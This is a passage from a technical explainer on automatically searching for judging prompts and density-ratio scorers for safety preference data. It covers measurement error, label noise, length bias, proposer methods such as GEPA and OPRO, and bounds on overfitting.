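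The same strong model did far worse as an LLM judge. It averaged 50.0% on RewardBench, which is chance, even with the instructions that Xu and colleagues wrote for the density ratio. The ratio reached 77.2% without any instructions. This shows that a model can contain a usable preference that it fails to express as a verdict, but the size of the gap probably depends a lot on how they asked for the verdict. Wang and colleagues tested a different 7-billion-parameter Mistral model as a judge on the same benchmark. It scored 53.8% when it had to name the better answer, and 72.1% when it graded each answer and they took the average grade.

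The ratio's accuracy also depends on the choice of the two models. Across 221 pairings, Xu and colleagues found that the ratio became more accurate as the gap in alignment between the models widened, and fell to about 50% accuracy when there was almost no gap. But a wider gap did not always help. Their best pairing compared a preference-tuned Mistral model with an instruction-tuned one. Replacing the instruction-tuned model with the raw base model, which should widen the gap, lowered the overall score from 77.2% to 71.9% and the safety score from 82.4% to 62.8%.

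### How precise the number is

The tuning pairs are a sample, and another sample would give a different accuracy. The standard error of an accuracy a measured on n pairs is √(a(1 − a)/n). For 200 pairs at 80%, this is 2.8 percentage points, so the 95% interval runs from about 74% to 86%. Reducing the standard error to one point at the same accuracy takes 1,600 pairs.

This doesn't mean that a search on 200 pairs can detect only large improvements. Two prompts that judge the same pairs agree on most of them, and those pairs cancel out of the comparison. If the new prompt fixes b pairs and breaks c, its gain is (b − c)/n, with a standard error of:

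```
√( b + c − (b − c)²/n ) / n
```

For the second guideline in the worked run, which gained 2.5 points (9 fixes, 4 breaks), this gives the standard error of 1.8 points mentioned earlier. If the developer had scored the two prompts on separate samples of 200 pairs, the standard error would have been 4.7 points, and she would have needed about seven times as many pairs for the same precision. The number of changed pairs matters as much as the net gain. A rewrite that fixed 40 pairs and broke 35 would also gain 2.5 points, but with a standard error of 4.3 points.

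An LLM judge adds noise of its own when its verdicts vary between runs. Suppose the judge gives its usual verdict on each pair nine times out of ten. A single prompt's score on the same 200 pairs then has a standard deviation across runs of √(0.9 × 0.1/200), or 2.1 percentage points. Averaging three runs cuts this to 1.2 points.

In *p1*, Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026) separate this noise from real differences between prompts. The two add up to the spread of scores across a set of candidate prompts, and a search can make progress only if the real differences are large enough to detect through the noise. They measured both for 16 prompts, with 128 responses per prompt to every question. Prompt search worked on an instruction-following benchmark, where the real differences were larger than the noise, but made no progress on 30 competition mathematics problems, where the noise was larger.

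Using more mathematics problems in the search did not help, although some of the same problems had led to a successful search when used alone. Different problems favoured different prompts, so averaging over more of them brought the prompts' scores closer together. Gao and colleagues therefore kept only the two problems on which the prompts' scores differed most, and the resulting prompt also improved results on other mathematics benchmarks.

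They did not test preference pairs, but the same thing could happen there. If a tuning set mixes requests to spy on others with requests to find a tracker on one's own phone, a crude guideline against surveillance could have an average gain close to zero. Splitting the data by type of request would show the gain on one type and the loss on the other. However, a search on only a few pairs is much more likely to find a prompt that suits only those pairs.

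### What the labels can support

Even a perfect scorer can't reach 100% if some labels are wrong. The crowdworkers for *BeaverTails* agreed on 61% of harmlessness comparisons. Suppose every pair has a correct label and each annotator independently picks it with probability q. Two annotators then agree with probability q² + (1 − q)², which equals 0.61 when q is about 0.73. A scorer that was always right would therefore match a single annotator's labels about 73% of the time. These assumptions are crude, since many pairs probably have no correct answer, but a safety score in the low seventies may be close to the highest achievable.

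Wrong labels also shrink the measured improvements that guide the search. If a share e of the labels is wrong at random, the measured gain is the real gain multiplied by 1 − 2e. With 27% of labels wrong, a guideline that raises the scorer's true accuracy by 5 points raises its measured accuracy by only 2.3 points, which is less than one standard error for a score on 200 pairs.

Benchmarks usually remove some contested pairs before measuring accuracy. Of the 1,814 comparisons in MT-Bench, Wang and colleagues used the 1,132 on which the human verdicts were unanimous and not tied. However, 853 of the 1,814 have only one human verdict, so this filter cannot detect disagreement on them. Removing contested pairs makes the labels more reliable, but it also removes the pairs people find hardest, so the measured accuracy is a weaker guide to accuracy on ordinary data.

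A scorer can even exceed the limit set by random errors if it learns the annotators' shared habits. Length is the obvious case. If the chosen answer is the longer one in 130 of 200 pairs, the rule "prefer the longer answer" scores 65% without any regard to content. In safety data the pattern may run the other way, since refusals are often short. A developer can check for this by splitting the score:

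| Pairs | Before the guideline | After the guideline |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen answer longer (130) | 90 right | 108 right |
| Chosen answer shorter (70) | 30 right | 22 right |
| All (200) | 120 right | 130 right |

This invented guideline gains 10 pairs overall, so a greedy search would accept it. But it raises accuracy only on pairs where the longer answer is the chosen one and lowers it where the shorter answer is, so it has probably taught the scorer to prefer long answers. The same check works for headings, bullet points and apologetic openings.

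This tendency can then pass into a model trained on the scorer's labels. Xu and colleagues applied a length threshold when picking rejected answers, to keep the training pairs balanced. But when their scorer used the safety prompt for every request, the trained model's answers on AlpacaEval 2 were still 42% longer than with no instructions.

### Whether more accurate scorers train better models

Most developers want an accurate scorer because they plan to train a model on its labels. The table lists the accuracy of several scorers and the win rates of the models that Xu and colleagues trained on each scorer's labels. Before training, Llama-3-8B-Instruct won 22.9% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2 (corrected for length) and 22.3% on ArenaHard.

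| Scorer | RewardBench | AlpacaEval 2 | ArenaHard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio of instruction-tuned to base model | 67.0 | 23.3 | 23.5 |
| Ratio of preference-tuned to instruction-tuned model | 77.2 | 39.9 | 34.6 |
| The same, safety prompt throughout | 82.5 | 30.0 | 39.4 |
| The same, code prompt throughout | 83.0 | 36.0 | 30.4 |
| The same, prompt chosen by domain | 82.6 | 40.7 | 37.4 |
| ArmoRM, a trained reward model | 90.4 | 55.2 | 30.6 |

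Accuracy is informative at the low end, where the scorer at 67% was almost useless for training but the one at 77% was not. Above that, higher accuracy does not reliably produce a better trained model. The three prompted ratios have almost the same accuracy, yet their trained models differ by up to 11 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 9 on ArenaHard. ArmoRM is by far the most accurate, and its model came first on one benchmark but ranked below three of the four strongest-performing ratios on the other.

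One likely reason is that the two tasks differ. RewardBench measures whether a scorer can pick the better of two answers. For training, Xu and colleagues had the scorer pick the best of 32 answers from the same model. These answers probably resemble each other much more than a typical chosen and rejected answer do.

In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether more accurate judges train better models. Their judges checked answers to medical and scientific questions against lists of criteria, and the results served as rewards for training two small Qwen models. The judge either marked each criterion true or false or gave a rating from 0 to 10. With GPT-OSS-20B as the judge, ratings were less accurate than true-or-false marks in all four settings but trained the better model in seven of eight comparisons. With the smaller Qwen2.5-3B, ratings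 were more accurate in three of four settings but trained the better model in only three of eight comparisons.

Zhang and colleagues again attribute this to ties. Their training method samples eight answers to each question and trains the model on the differences between their rewards, so the model learns nothing when all eight rewards are the same. Ratings produced fewer tied answers in every setting, so a somewhat less accurate judge could still give the model more to learn from.

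Elsewhere in the study, the more accurate prompting methods also tended to train better models. Checking all criteria in one call instead of one at a time lowered accuracy in seven of eight settings and produced the better model in only six of 16 comparisons. Giving the verdict before the explanation was the most accurate format in five of eight settings and trained the best model in 12 of 16.

This is only indirect evidence about preference pairs, because the judges assessed single criteria. Many of the differences between trained models are also small, such as 0.158 against 0.164 on HealthBench. The correct labels came from a majority vote of three models, one of which also graded the trained models. That overlap should, if anything, have made accuracy and training results agree more. In a prompt search, a large gain in pairwise accuracy is probably worth having, but a gain of a point or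 two is weak evidence that the labels will train a better model. If compute allows, it is better to train a small model on the labels from each of the last few candidate prompts and compare the results.

### Replacing human labels with a model's verdicts

Human labels are the main expense of the search, so a search without them would be cheaper. *LLM Prompt Duel Optimizer* (Wu, Verma and colleagues, 2025) searches for prompts without using any labels, though it optimises prompts for answering questions, not for judging. A model answers the same question with each of two prompts, and a judge picks the better response. A prompt's score is the number of other prompts that it beats more than half the time.

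Comparing every pair of prompts would take too many verdicts, so the method selects which pairs to compare in duels. It keeps a running estimate of how often each prompt beats each of the others, and of how uncertain that estimate is. In each round, it picks a prompt that could plausibly turn out to be the best, then the rival most likely to beat it among those where the result is still uncertain. For the reasoning tasks, the search started with 20 prompts and ran for 30 rounds of 25 duels. After rounds 10 and 20, it replaced the ten weakest prompts with variants of the top three.

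With Llama-3.3-70B as the judge, this method beat the other label-free methods on 13 of 16 reasoning tasks. How well it works depends on whether the judge can recognise a correct answer. When two prompts gave different answers, Llama picked the right one 89% of the time on a task about tracking swapped objects, but only 59% of the time on one about geometric shapes. On the geometry task, the search returned a prompt with 59.8% accuracy. Using labels to choose from the same candidates gave 71.2%, so the judge had missed better prompts. Claude 4.5 Sonnet picked the right geometry answer 87% of the time, and using it as the judge led to better prompts.

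The method could also favour prompts that suit the judge's preferences. Wu and colleagues checked this on open-ended questions, where Llama had both guided the search and graded the results. Four models from other families graded the same answers against reference answers, and all four scored the new method's prompts higher than the main rival's, by 0.09 to 0.20 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.18 for Llama. Ten people also compared answers to 20 questions on which Llama's grades differed, and on average 87% of them agreed with Llama. So the gains were not specific to one model's grading, although different models may well share some preferences, and 20 questions is a small sample.

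A developer could apply the same idea to judging guidelines by having a stronger model label the preference pairs. Pairwise accuracy would then measure agreement with that model. Suppose the prompt found by the search agrees with the stronger model on 95% of pairs, and the stronger model agrees with people on 80%. The prompt could agree with people on anywhere from 75% to 85% of pairs, depending on whether its disagreements with the stronger model add errors or correct them. If the prompt agreed with the stronger model on every pair, it would agree with people on 80% and repeat all of the stronger model's mistakes.

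The 80% in that calculation has to come from human labels. Badshah and colleagues offer a more elaborate guarantee, which also needs human labels. Their method lets a judge abstain when its average probability over both orders is close to 50%, and uses labelled pairs to set the cut-off. For a target error rate of 10%, the number of errors among accepted verdicts on the labelled pairs must be at least one below 10% of those verdicts, so 100 accepted verdicts may include at most nine errors. The expected error rate among accepted verdicts on new pairs from the same source then stays within the target. About 200 labelled pairs were enough for most of the benefit.

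The drawback is that the judge may abstain on most pairs. On PKU-SafeRLHF, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge kept only 14% of its verdicts, and the 14-billion-parameter one kept 20%. The guarantee also fails when the cut-off is set using labels from an easier source. When Badshah and colleagues set the cut-off on RewardBench and applied it to MT-Bench, the error rate was between 15.7% and 19.3% instead of 10%. A developer can therefore use a model's verdicts to guide the search, but she still needs a few hundred human labels on the kind of pairs the scorer will judge to measure the result's accuracy.

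## How the proposer writes candidate guidelines

A search can only choose among the guidelines that the proposer writes, and those depend largely on the information the developer gives it. In the flatmate pair, an LLM judge using the seed prompt picks answer B, which explains how to mirror the messages, although the annotator chose the refusal. The table gives invented examples of what a proposer might write from four inputs.

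| What the proposer sees | Candidate guideline |
|---|---|
| Only the current prompt | "Prefer the answer that is accurate, clear and complete." |
| Earlier prompts with their scores | "Prefer the answer that avoids harm and respects other people." |
| Pairs that the scorer got wrong | "Prefer the answer that gives no practical help with secretly monitoring another person." |
| The judge's reasoning on those pairs, with a written diagnosis | "Judge an answer by what its steps would let the user do. An opening remark about privacy does not make them harmless." |

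If the proposer is given only the current prompt, it has no information about the failure and could easily make it worse, since B is the more complete answer. If it is given past scores, it might write another guideline about harm, because prompts about harm got 127 and 131 pairs right while a prompt about detail got 114. The scores still don't show which pairs are wrong. If it is given the flatmate pair itself, it can address the mistake directly, but perhaps too narrowly, with a guideline about secret monitoring that doesn't cover a request to forge a landlord's signature.

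The judge's reasoning can help the proposer diagnose an error. Suppose the judge called response B responsible because it began with a line about privacy. The proposer can then see that the judge treated a disclaimer as evidence of safety, and a guideline against that mistake also covers forgery. However, a judge's explanation may not reflect what actually determined its verdict, and a density-ratio reward gives only probabilities, with no explanation.

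The two guidelines that Xu and colleagues found by search, against hate and in favour of respectful dialogue, are so general that a model could have written them without seeing any preference pairs.

### Three early proposers

The basic designs date from 2022 and 2023. Zhou, Muresanu and colleagues introduced APE in *Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers* (2022). They gave a model a few solved examples, asked it to infer the instruction behind them, and kept the candidate that scored best. Having the model reword the best candidates over further rounds added little.

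*Large Language Models as Optimizers* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes OPRO, which gives the proposer a list of past prompts in ascending order of score, along with a few task examples, and asks for a better prompt. One resulting prompt, "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step", scored 80.2% on school mathematics problems, compared with 71.8% for "Let's think step by step".

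For ProTeGi, described in *Automatic Prompt Optimization with "Gradient Descent" and Beam Search*, Pryzant, Iter and colleagues (2023) had a model read four errors at a time, write a criticism of the prompt, and then edit the prompt to address it. They called the criticism a "gradient", by analogy with the numerical signal that gives the direction in which to adjust a model's weights during training.

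### GEPA, step by step

*GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) gives the proposer full traces. Its optimiser rewrites the prompt instead of appending to it. Zhou and Cheng used this optimiser as their point of comparison.

1. Split the labelled data into a feedback set, which the proposer can learn from, and a validation set, which only provides scores. Score the seed prompt on the validation set and put it in a pool.
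2. Pick a prompt from the pool and run it on a few feedback examples, recording the model's reasoning and output.
3. Attach a score to each run, plus any text that explains the score, such as a program's error message or a list of failed criteria.
4. Have a model read the prompt, the runs and the feedback, diagnose what in the prompt led to success or failure, and write a revised prompt.
5. Run the revised prompt on the same few examples. If its average score is higher, add it to the pool and score it on the validation set. Otherwise discard it.
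6. Go back to step 2 until the budget runs out, then return the prompt with the highest average validation score.

Preference labels give step 3 very little information. The label on the flatmate pair records that A was better, but not whether the annotator objected to the spying instructions in B or liked the alternatives in A. Agrawal and colleagues suggest adding human graders' written explanations where available. A developer who is still collecting labels could ask annotators to explain each one in a sentence.

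GEPA is also distinctive in how it chooses the prompt in step 2. For each validation example, it records which prompts in the pool scored highest. It drops any prompt that another prompt dominates (does at least as well on every example and better on some). It then picks one of the rest at random, favouring prompts that are among the best on many examples. A prompt with a mediocre average can survive if it handles some examples that the others get wrong.

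On preference pairs, GEPA chooses almost evenly among the prompts it could revise. Each verdict is either right or wrong, so a prompt is among the best on every pair it gets right and on every pair that all the prompts get wrong. If the pool contains two prompts that score 136 and 127 out of 200, and neither dominates the other, GEPA will revise the weaker one almost half the time.

On six tasks, including mathematics, instruction following and questions that require several searches, GEPA raised the average score of GPT-4.1 Mini by 12.19 points and that of Qwen3 8B by 9.62. The main competing method, MIPROv2, raised them by 5.64 and 2.61. MIPROv2 succeeds the method that Opsahl-Ong, Ryan and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Optimizing Instructions and Demonstrations for Multi-Stage Language Model Programs*. It has a model write several instructions, collects worked examples from successful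 runs, and searches for the best combination of the two. It uses a statistical model of past scores to predict which combinations are worth trying, which reduces the number of evaluations.

GEPA's lead over MIPROv2 has partly held up. Chen (2026), in *Simplicity Goes Far*, ran both on the same six benchmarks and found GEPA ahead by 4.3 points with GPT-4.1-mini and 4.9 with Qwen3-8B, down from 6.6 and 7.0. On the nine tasks in *PrefPO* (2026), however, MIPROv2 came first on three, GEPA on two, and the method introduced in that paper on four.

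GEPA's gain comes partly from how it picks the prompt to revise, as well as from better diagnosis. Agrawal and colleagues compared selection rules using Qwen3 8B on four tasks, keeping the rest of the method the same. Their own rule gained 12.44 points over the seed prompt, while a greedy rule that always revised the best prompt gained 6.05, so about half the gain depended on not being greedy. Keeping the best four prompts gained only 5.11, although Pryzant and colleagues had found that keeping four beat a greedy search by 3 to 4 points on three tasks.

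### Training on deliberately wrong answers

If a proposer learns about the task from the scorer's errors, then feedback based on wrong answers should produce worse prompts. Melcer, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization*, tested this using Claude 3.7 Sonnet and three datasets:

- GPQA Diamond, which contains expert-level science questions
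- Web of Lies, which contains puzzles about who is telling the truth
- Multistep Arithmetic, which contains calculations with invented operators

Each search used 30 training questions, three in each of ten rounds. The feedback contained correct answers in some searches and false answers in others. The false answer was the next option in the list for GPQA, a random answer for Web of Lies, and the true result shifted by up to 10 for arithmetic. Each question always had the same false answer.

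They also compared two rules for accepting prompts. Naive selection replaced the old prompt with each new one. In validated selection, the proposer wrote three prompts per round, and the best replaced the current prompt only if it scored higher on 50 validation questions. Validated selection is a form of greedy acceptance in which the proposer rewrites the prompt instead of appending to it. They ran each setting 30 times with naive selection but only five times with validated selection, which uses far more tokens.

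Wrong answers caused no significant loss in any of the 12 comparisons (the smallest p-value was 0.20). The comparisons covered three datasets, both selection rules and two ways of writing prompts, either directly from the errors or after writing a separate criticism. Leaving the answers out caused a significant loss only on Web of Lies with naive selection. That was also the only setting where writing a separate criticism was significantly better than rewriting directly.

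Validated selection did not significantly beat naive selection in these experiments, but it did in one later experiment on Web of Lies. There, a model graded each answer from 0 to 100, and its comments replaced the answer key as feedback. When Melcer and colleagues repeated that experiment with more runs, validated selection beat naive selection when the proposer wrote five candidates per round (p = 0.0014), but not when it wrote one (p = 0.44). The benefit seems to have come from having more chances to find a good prompt rather than from rejecting bad ones.

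The results for validated selection are weak because there were so few runs. A test's statistical power is the probability that it detects a real effect of a given size. For a large effect (0.8 standard deviations), each comparison of correct and wrong answers had a power of 0.79 with naive selection but only 0.12 with validated selection. The comparisons between the two selection rules had a power of only 0.18. The study provides decent evidence that wrong answers do no great harm when a search accepts every rewrite, but almost none about searches that use greedy acceptance.

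The labels used for scoring may also matter more than those the proposer reads. In searches with wrong training answers, making the validation answers wrong as well lowered accuracy on Multistep Arithmetic (p = 0.024). This was an exploratory test with five runs on each side, and the other two datasets showed no significant loss. But the result makes sense, because the validation answers determine which prompt the search keeps.

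Melcer and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that optimisation mostly teaches the answer format and general habits, such as reasoning step by step, not giving up and answering "unknown", or keeping answers within the length limit. A proposer can learn these from wrong answers too. Two other results fit this explanation. Asking a model to improve the prompt without showing it any data significantly raised accuracy on GPQA and arithmetic, though not on Web of Lies. And after 100 rounds of training on the same false answers, the model still hadn't learned to give them.

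One of the best prompts found for Web of Lies included the false statement that the puzzles always have definite answers, when "unknown" is sometimes correct. This statement came from a model that had graded an answer wrongly. It raised accuracy because Claude answered "unknown" far too often.

### Why a higher score doesn't reveal the annotators' reasons

The same thing can happen with preference pairs. "Read both answers to the end before deciding" might raise an LLM judge's pairwise accuracy by several points, yet it has nothing to do with safety. A guideline that mentions safety may also work for some other reason. The one about secret monitoring could help partly by making the judge favour short answers, because refusals tend to be short. A higher score means that the scorer agrees with the annotators more often, but the guidelines may not express the annotators' reasons, so a developer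 shouldn't publish a searched prompt as a description of what her annotators value.

Wrong labels would probably do more harm here than in Melcer and colleagues' experiments, though. Claude can often work out the answer to a science question even if the answer key is wrong, but for a preference pair, the label may be the proposer's only evidence of which criterion the annotators applied. If the labels on the flatmate pair were swapped, the proposer might well write "Prefer the answer that does what the user asked", which is the opposite of what the annotator wanted.

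A developer can test this by running a second search in which the proposer is given swapped labels but the candidates are still scored on the true ones. If the second search does as well as the first, the proposer made little use of the labels. For a search the size of the earlier worked run, this test would cost less than $32.

Whoever runs the search can put general habits, such as reading both answers in full, into the seed prompt beforehand. New guidelines then have to improve on a judge that already has those habits, so they are more likely to contain something about the domain. This is less necessary with a density-ratio reward, because its two models never write a verdict and so can't get the format wrong. A guideline could still raise that scorer's accuracy by favouring a certain tone or length.

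### Which edits go with higher scores

Gong and Wen (2026), in *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't*, studied individual edits instead of whole searches. They collected 2,095 prompt revisions made by MIPROv2 across five models and 11 reasoning benchmarks, and recorded how each revision changed accuracy. GPT-4o rated the prompts on 12 features, such as clarity, and a program searched the added text for certain kinds of phrase.

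They then compared revisions that increased a feature with revisions that didn't, weighting the data so that both groups started from similar prompts. Four associations remained significant after correction for the number of tests.

| Edit | Type of task | Difference in accuracy gain |
|---|---|---|
| More prompting to monitor one's own reasoning | Sequential | +6.2 points |
| More redundant or irrelevant text | Sequential | −6.0 points |
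| Added reminders such as "make sure to" | Mathematics | −10.3 points |
| Added demands to be brief or simple | Logic | −8.3 points |

These are associations, and Gong and Wen do not claim they are causal. An optimiser tends to add reminders after a prompt has failed, so a reminder may be a sign of failure rather than its cause. A single revision also often changes several things. The mathematics result comes mostly from one dataset, MultiArith, where the unadjusted difference was −27.7 points, compared with −1.9 on GSM8K. The models already averaged 97% on these two datasets, so edits could lower scores much more than they could raise them.

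On sequential tasks, the finding about self-monitoring is better supported than the one about redundant text, because a simple count of words about reasoning gave nearly the same result (+6.4 points). Gong and Wen use word count as a rough check on the finding about redundant text, but longer prompts went with a gain of 9.7 points on the same tasks. In a further 17,708 revisions from GEPA and another optimiser, TextGrad, longer prompts also went with a gain on sequential tasks, though a much smaller one (1.7 points).

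None of these benchmarks involves preference pairs, so the study can't show which safety criteria help a judge. It does suggest that general advice can help on one kind of task and hurt on another, which is likely true of judges too. For instance, GPT-4o was most accurate on RewardBench when it compared answers without writing out its reasoning, so a guideline that asks for careful reasoning could lower its score.

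### Worked examples instead of instructions

A developer can also put worked examples in the judge's prompt instead of describing what she wants. Each example is a preference pair with its correct verdict, and a search can look for the best set of examples just as it looks for the best guidelines.

In 2024, optimising a prompt's examples seemed to work better than optimising its instructions. *Teach Better or Show Smarter?* (Wan, Sun and colleagues, 2024) compared the two on more than 20 tasks with Google's PaLM 2. Choosing examples by random search, with the unoptimised instruction "Let's think step by step", beat instructions from much more elaborate optimisers, and optimising both worked best.

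Opsahl-Ong and colleagues also found examples more useful than instructions on most of their seven tasks. One of the largest gaps was on diagnosing heart disease from patient data, where optimised instructions scored 25.8% and optimised examples 79.2%. The seed prompt for that task contained no diagnostic criteria, and the proposer failed to infer them. The exception was a question-answering task in which the required answer format depended on whether the answer was a person, a date or a place. Instructions scored 14.6% on that task, examples 10.4% and the two together 23.3%.

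Safety judging resembles both of these tasks. A seed prompt such as "You are a helpful AI assistant" contains no criteria either, which favours examples. But the rules are often conditional. For example, a judge should prefer a helpful response when a user wants to find a tracker on their own phone, but a refusal when they want to put one on someone else's. One sentence can state this distinction, which a few examples may not make clear.

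With newer models, instructions have become more important relative to examples. On GPT-4.1 Mini, GEPA's instructions alone produced more than twice the gain of MIPROv2's instructions and examples together. Agrawal and colleagues attribute this mainly to models getting better at following instructions and reflecting on their mistakes, but also to GEPA's design. GEPA's prompts were also up to 9.2 times shorter than MIPROv2's. For a judge, four worked pairs with 200-word answers add at least 1,600 words to the prompt for every verdict, while a guideline adds perhaps 20.

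Examples can also go to the proposer instead of the judge, which keeps the final prompt short. Chen tested how much of GEPA's gain this simple approach, essentially APE run for longer, could match. In each round, the proposer was given a few random labelled examples, but no error reports, traces or diagnosis, and wrote a new prompt. The new prompt replaced the current one if it scored higher on validation data.

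With GPT-4.1-mini, the simple method and GEPA both averaged 61.14 across the six benchmarks, up from 50.20 for the initial prompts. The simple method used 55% fewer model runs than GEPA and cost an average of $7.70 per benchmark, compared with $11.34 for GEPA. With Qwen3-8B, the simple method averaged 62.05 and GEPA averaged 62.46.

The two methods have equal averages, but their scores differ by task. GEPA was ahead by 6.0 points on HotpotQA, which requires several searches per question, and by 4.7 on LiveBench-Math. The simple method was ahead by 5.0 points on HoVer, which tests finding evidence for claims, and by 4.0 on PUPA, which tests removing private information from requests. These are single runs, and the tie is partly due to Chen's decision to increase the HoVer budget more than tenfold after a small run did badly. With the small run's score, the simple method's average would have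 been 59.6.

PUPA is the closest of the six to safety judging. The simple method's prompt for PUPA had 270 tokens and was built around one general rule about what to remove. GEPA's had 1,180 tokens and included exceptions drawn from particular traces. Chen believes these exceptions did not generalize to the test requests. A proposer that studies the flatmate pair in detail could make the same mistake by writing rules about flatmates and messaging apps.

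Chen also tested whether training the proposer helps, using StablePrompt, which updates the proposer's weights by reinforcement learning. On standard classification tasks, the trained proposer's prompts averaged 76.7%, while an untrained proposer's averaged 77.1% at about a third of the cost. Training helped by 2.3 points on a set of open-ended tasks. Picking the better of two answers is much more like classification, so a developer should probably start with an untrained proposer and randomly chosen preference pairs. She can then add the scorer's errors or reasoning, and keep the addition only if it produces a more accurate scorer for the same number of verdicts.

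## Overfitting to the tuning pairs

A prompt found by search usually scores higher on the tuning pairs than on new ones. One reason is selection bias. The search keeps the highest-scoring candidate, and the highest of several noisy scores tends to be too high. Also, if the proposer reads the tuning pairs, it can write guidelines that fit only those pairs.

Selection bias can occur without memorisation. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) points out that it appears whenever researchers use the same labelled data to choose a prompt and report its score.

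### The luck of the best candidate

Suppose a developer scores 20 prompts on 200 preference pairs, and every prompt has a true accuracy of 80%. Each measured score then has a standard error of 2.8 points. If the errors are independent, the highest of the 20 scores is on average 1.87 standard errors, or 5.3 points, too high. The best-scoring prompt therefore appears to be about 85% accurate purely by chance.

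Prompts for the same scorer don't err independently, though. Two unrelated prompts with 80% accuracy would disagree on 32% of pairs (one right, the other wrong), while two variants of one prompt might disagree on 15%. Only those disagreements help to pick the winner. If any two prompts disagree on a share d of the n pairs, the average luck of the best of K equally good prompts is:

```
κ(K) × √( d / (2n) )
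```

Here κ(K) is the average maximum of K draws from a standard normal distribution, which is 1.16 for 5 draws and 1.87 for 20. With 15% disagreement on 200 pairs, the best of 20 prompts appears 3.6 points more accurate than it is.

That level of disagreement is realistic. *ESPO* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) scored candidate prompts on 500 held-out examples and found an average correlation of 0.48 between the results of two prompts. At 80% accuracy, two prompts with that correlation disagree on about 17% of examples, and the bias is 3.8 points. The candidates came from four rewriting strategies, so prompts that differ only in their appended guidelines probably agree more often.

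In a real search, some candidates are better than others, so part of the winner's lead is genuine. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) give the genuine share as s²/(s² + e²), where s is the spread of the candidates' true accuracies and e is the part of the measurement error that differs between them. In the example with 15% disagreement, e is 1.9 points. If s is 2 points, the best of 20 candidates leads the average by 5.2 points, of which 2.7 are genuine and 2.5 are luck. When Hu and Tang selected prompts on only 16 items, between 1% and 51% of the winner's lead was genuine.

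### How greedy rounds add to the error

A greedy search repeats this selection every round. Suppose no candidate guideline affects true accuracy, the proposer writes five per round, and any two prompts disagree on 15% of 200 pairs. Ignoring ties, the first round accepts a guideline 83% of the time, because the seed has a one in six chance of scoring highest among the six prompts. The average reported gain is 2.5 points after one round. If the search continued after failed rounds, the average gain would be 3.4 points after three rounds and 4.4 after ten.

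The gain slows because later candidates have to beat a score already inflated by an earlier winner's luck. Hu and Tang call this lock-in. It keeps out some worthless guidelines, but it may also keep out a real improvement that had only average luck.

This calculation assumes that each new prompt's luck is independent of the current prompt's. But appending a guideline leaves most verdicts unchanged, so the new prompt keeps much of the current one's luck and adds some of its own. If it kept all of that luck, each round would add about 2.3 points, or nearly 7 after three rounds. In a real search, the total should be between 3.4 and 7 points.

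The greedy rule can also accept harmful guidelines. If a guideline lowers true accuracy by 2 points and its measured effect has a standard error of 2 points, the rule accepts it 16% of the time. When accepted, it appears to gain about 1 point on average. Hu and Tang found that such candidates are common. After the first rewrite of a one-sentence prompt, only 4% to 39% of further rewrites were real improvements, depending on the model and task.

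In an experiment to measure the total error, Qwen models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters rewrote their own instructions for up to 20 rounds, with four candidates per round. The tasks were sorting questions by type (TREC), sorting banking requests (Banking77) and solving school mathematics problems (GSM8K). The search used the same selection items in every round, and the true gain was measured on 600 other items.

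| Selection items | Average overstatement of the gain after 11 to 20 rounds |
|---|---|
| 16 | 13.6 points |
| 64 | 7.2 points |
| 256 | 1.7 points |

### A bound from counting the possible prompts

The averages above depend on assumptions about how prompts differ. A developer can also bound the error without these assumptions, provided the proposer never sees the tuning pairs or any scores on them.

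1. Take one prompt written before anyone scores it. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability that its accuracy on n independent pairs exceeds its true accuracy by g or more is at most e^(−2ng²).
2. Each round has at most N + 1 outcomes, since the search accepts one of N candidates or none. These outcomes are the only information about the pairs that can reach the proposer. If its random choices are fixed in advance, T rounds can therefore end in at most (N + 1)^T different prompts.
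3. The probability that at least one of those prompts scores g too high is at most (N + 1)^T × e^(−2ng²). Setting this equal to δ and solving for g gives the bound.

```
measured accuracy − true accuracy ≤ √( (T ln(N + 1) + ln(1/δ)) / (2n) )
```

The bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ. For five candidates, three rounds, 500 pairs and δ = 0.05, there are at most 216 possible prompts and the gap is at most 9.1 points. Stopping at the first failed round reduces the maximum number of prompts to 156, but lowers the bound only to 9.0 points. The bound for a single prompt chosen in advance is 5.5 points, so the search adds less than 4 points to the bound.

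Trying more prompts raises the bound only a little, because the bound depends on the logarithm of their number. Doubling the candidates per round raises it to 10.1 points, and doubling the rounds raises it to 11.7. But the bound is loose. With 15% disagreement, the best of 16 equally good prompts gains an average of only 2.2 points from luck on 500 pairs. On the 200 pairs of the earlier worked run, the bound is 14.5 points, which is too large to show that any of the 8-point gain was real.

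The argument weakens if the proposer receives scores, as it does in OPRO. By the third round it would have received 11 scores (one for the seed and ten for candidates), each with 501 possible values. Accounting for every possible combination of these scores raises the bound from 9 points to 27.

If the proposer reads the tuning pairs themselves, the argument fails, because the text of each candidate then depends on the pairs and there is no list of 216 prompts fixed before the data. A proposer could write "Prefer the refusal when the user's flatmate has become secretive" and add a similar line for every other request. That prompt might get all 500 tuning pairs right and be no better than the seed on new ones.

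### Bounds from the probability of the text

Another bound holds even when the proposer has read every pair. Instead of counting the prompts that a search could reach, it covers all possible prompts and divides the error probability δ among them unequally. The share of prompt p is P(p), the probability that a language model assigns to its text without having seen the tuning pairs. These shares add up to at most 1, so the total error probability is still at most δ:

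```
measured accuracy − true accuracy ≤ √( (ln(1/P(p)) + ln(1/δ)) / (2n) )
```

This is a simple relative of the PAC-Bayes bounds, which put an upper limit on a learned rule's error based on how far the rule departs from an expectation set beforehand. Akinwande and colleagues applied these bounds to prompts in 2023, and on large datasets the bounds were within a few percentage points of the true error.

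Madras, Safyan and Zhang (2025), in *Prompts Generalize with Low Data*, tried the approach with 150 to 300 examples, using Gemini 2.0 Flash to detect hate speech in online comments. They described the task to the model that computed P(p), which makes short, obvious prompts more probable. They ran one search for the prompt that was most accurate on the training examples and another for the prompt with the best bound on the error. The table gives error rates in percent, with every bound recalculated for 160 examples.

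| Prompt | Log-probability | Training error | Test error | Bound on error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
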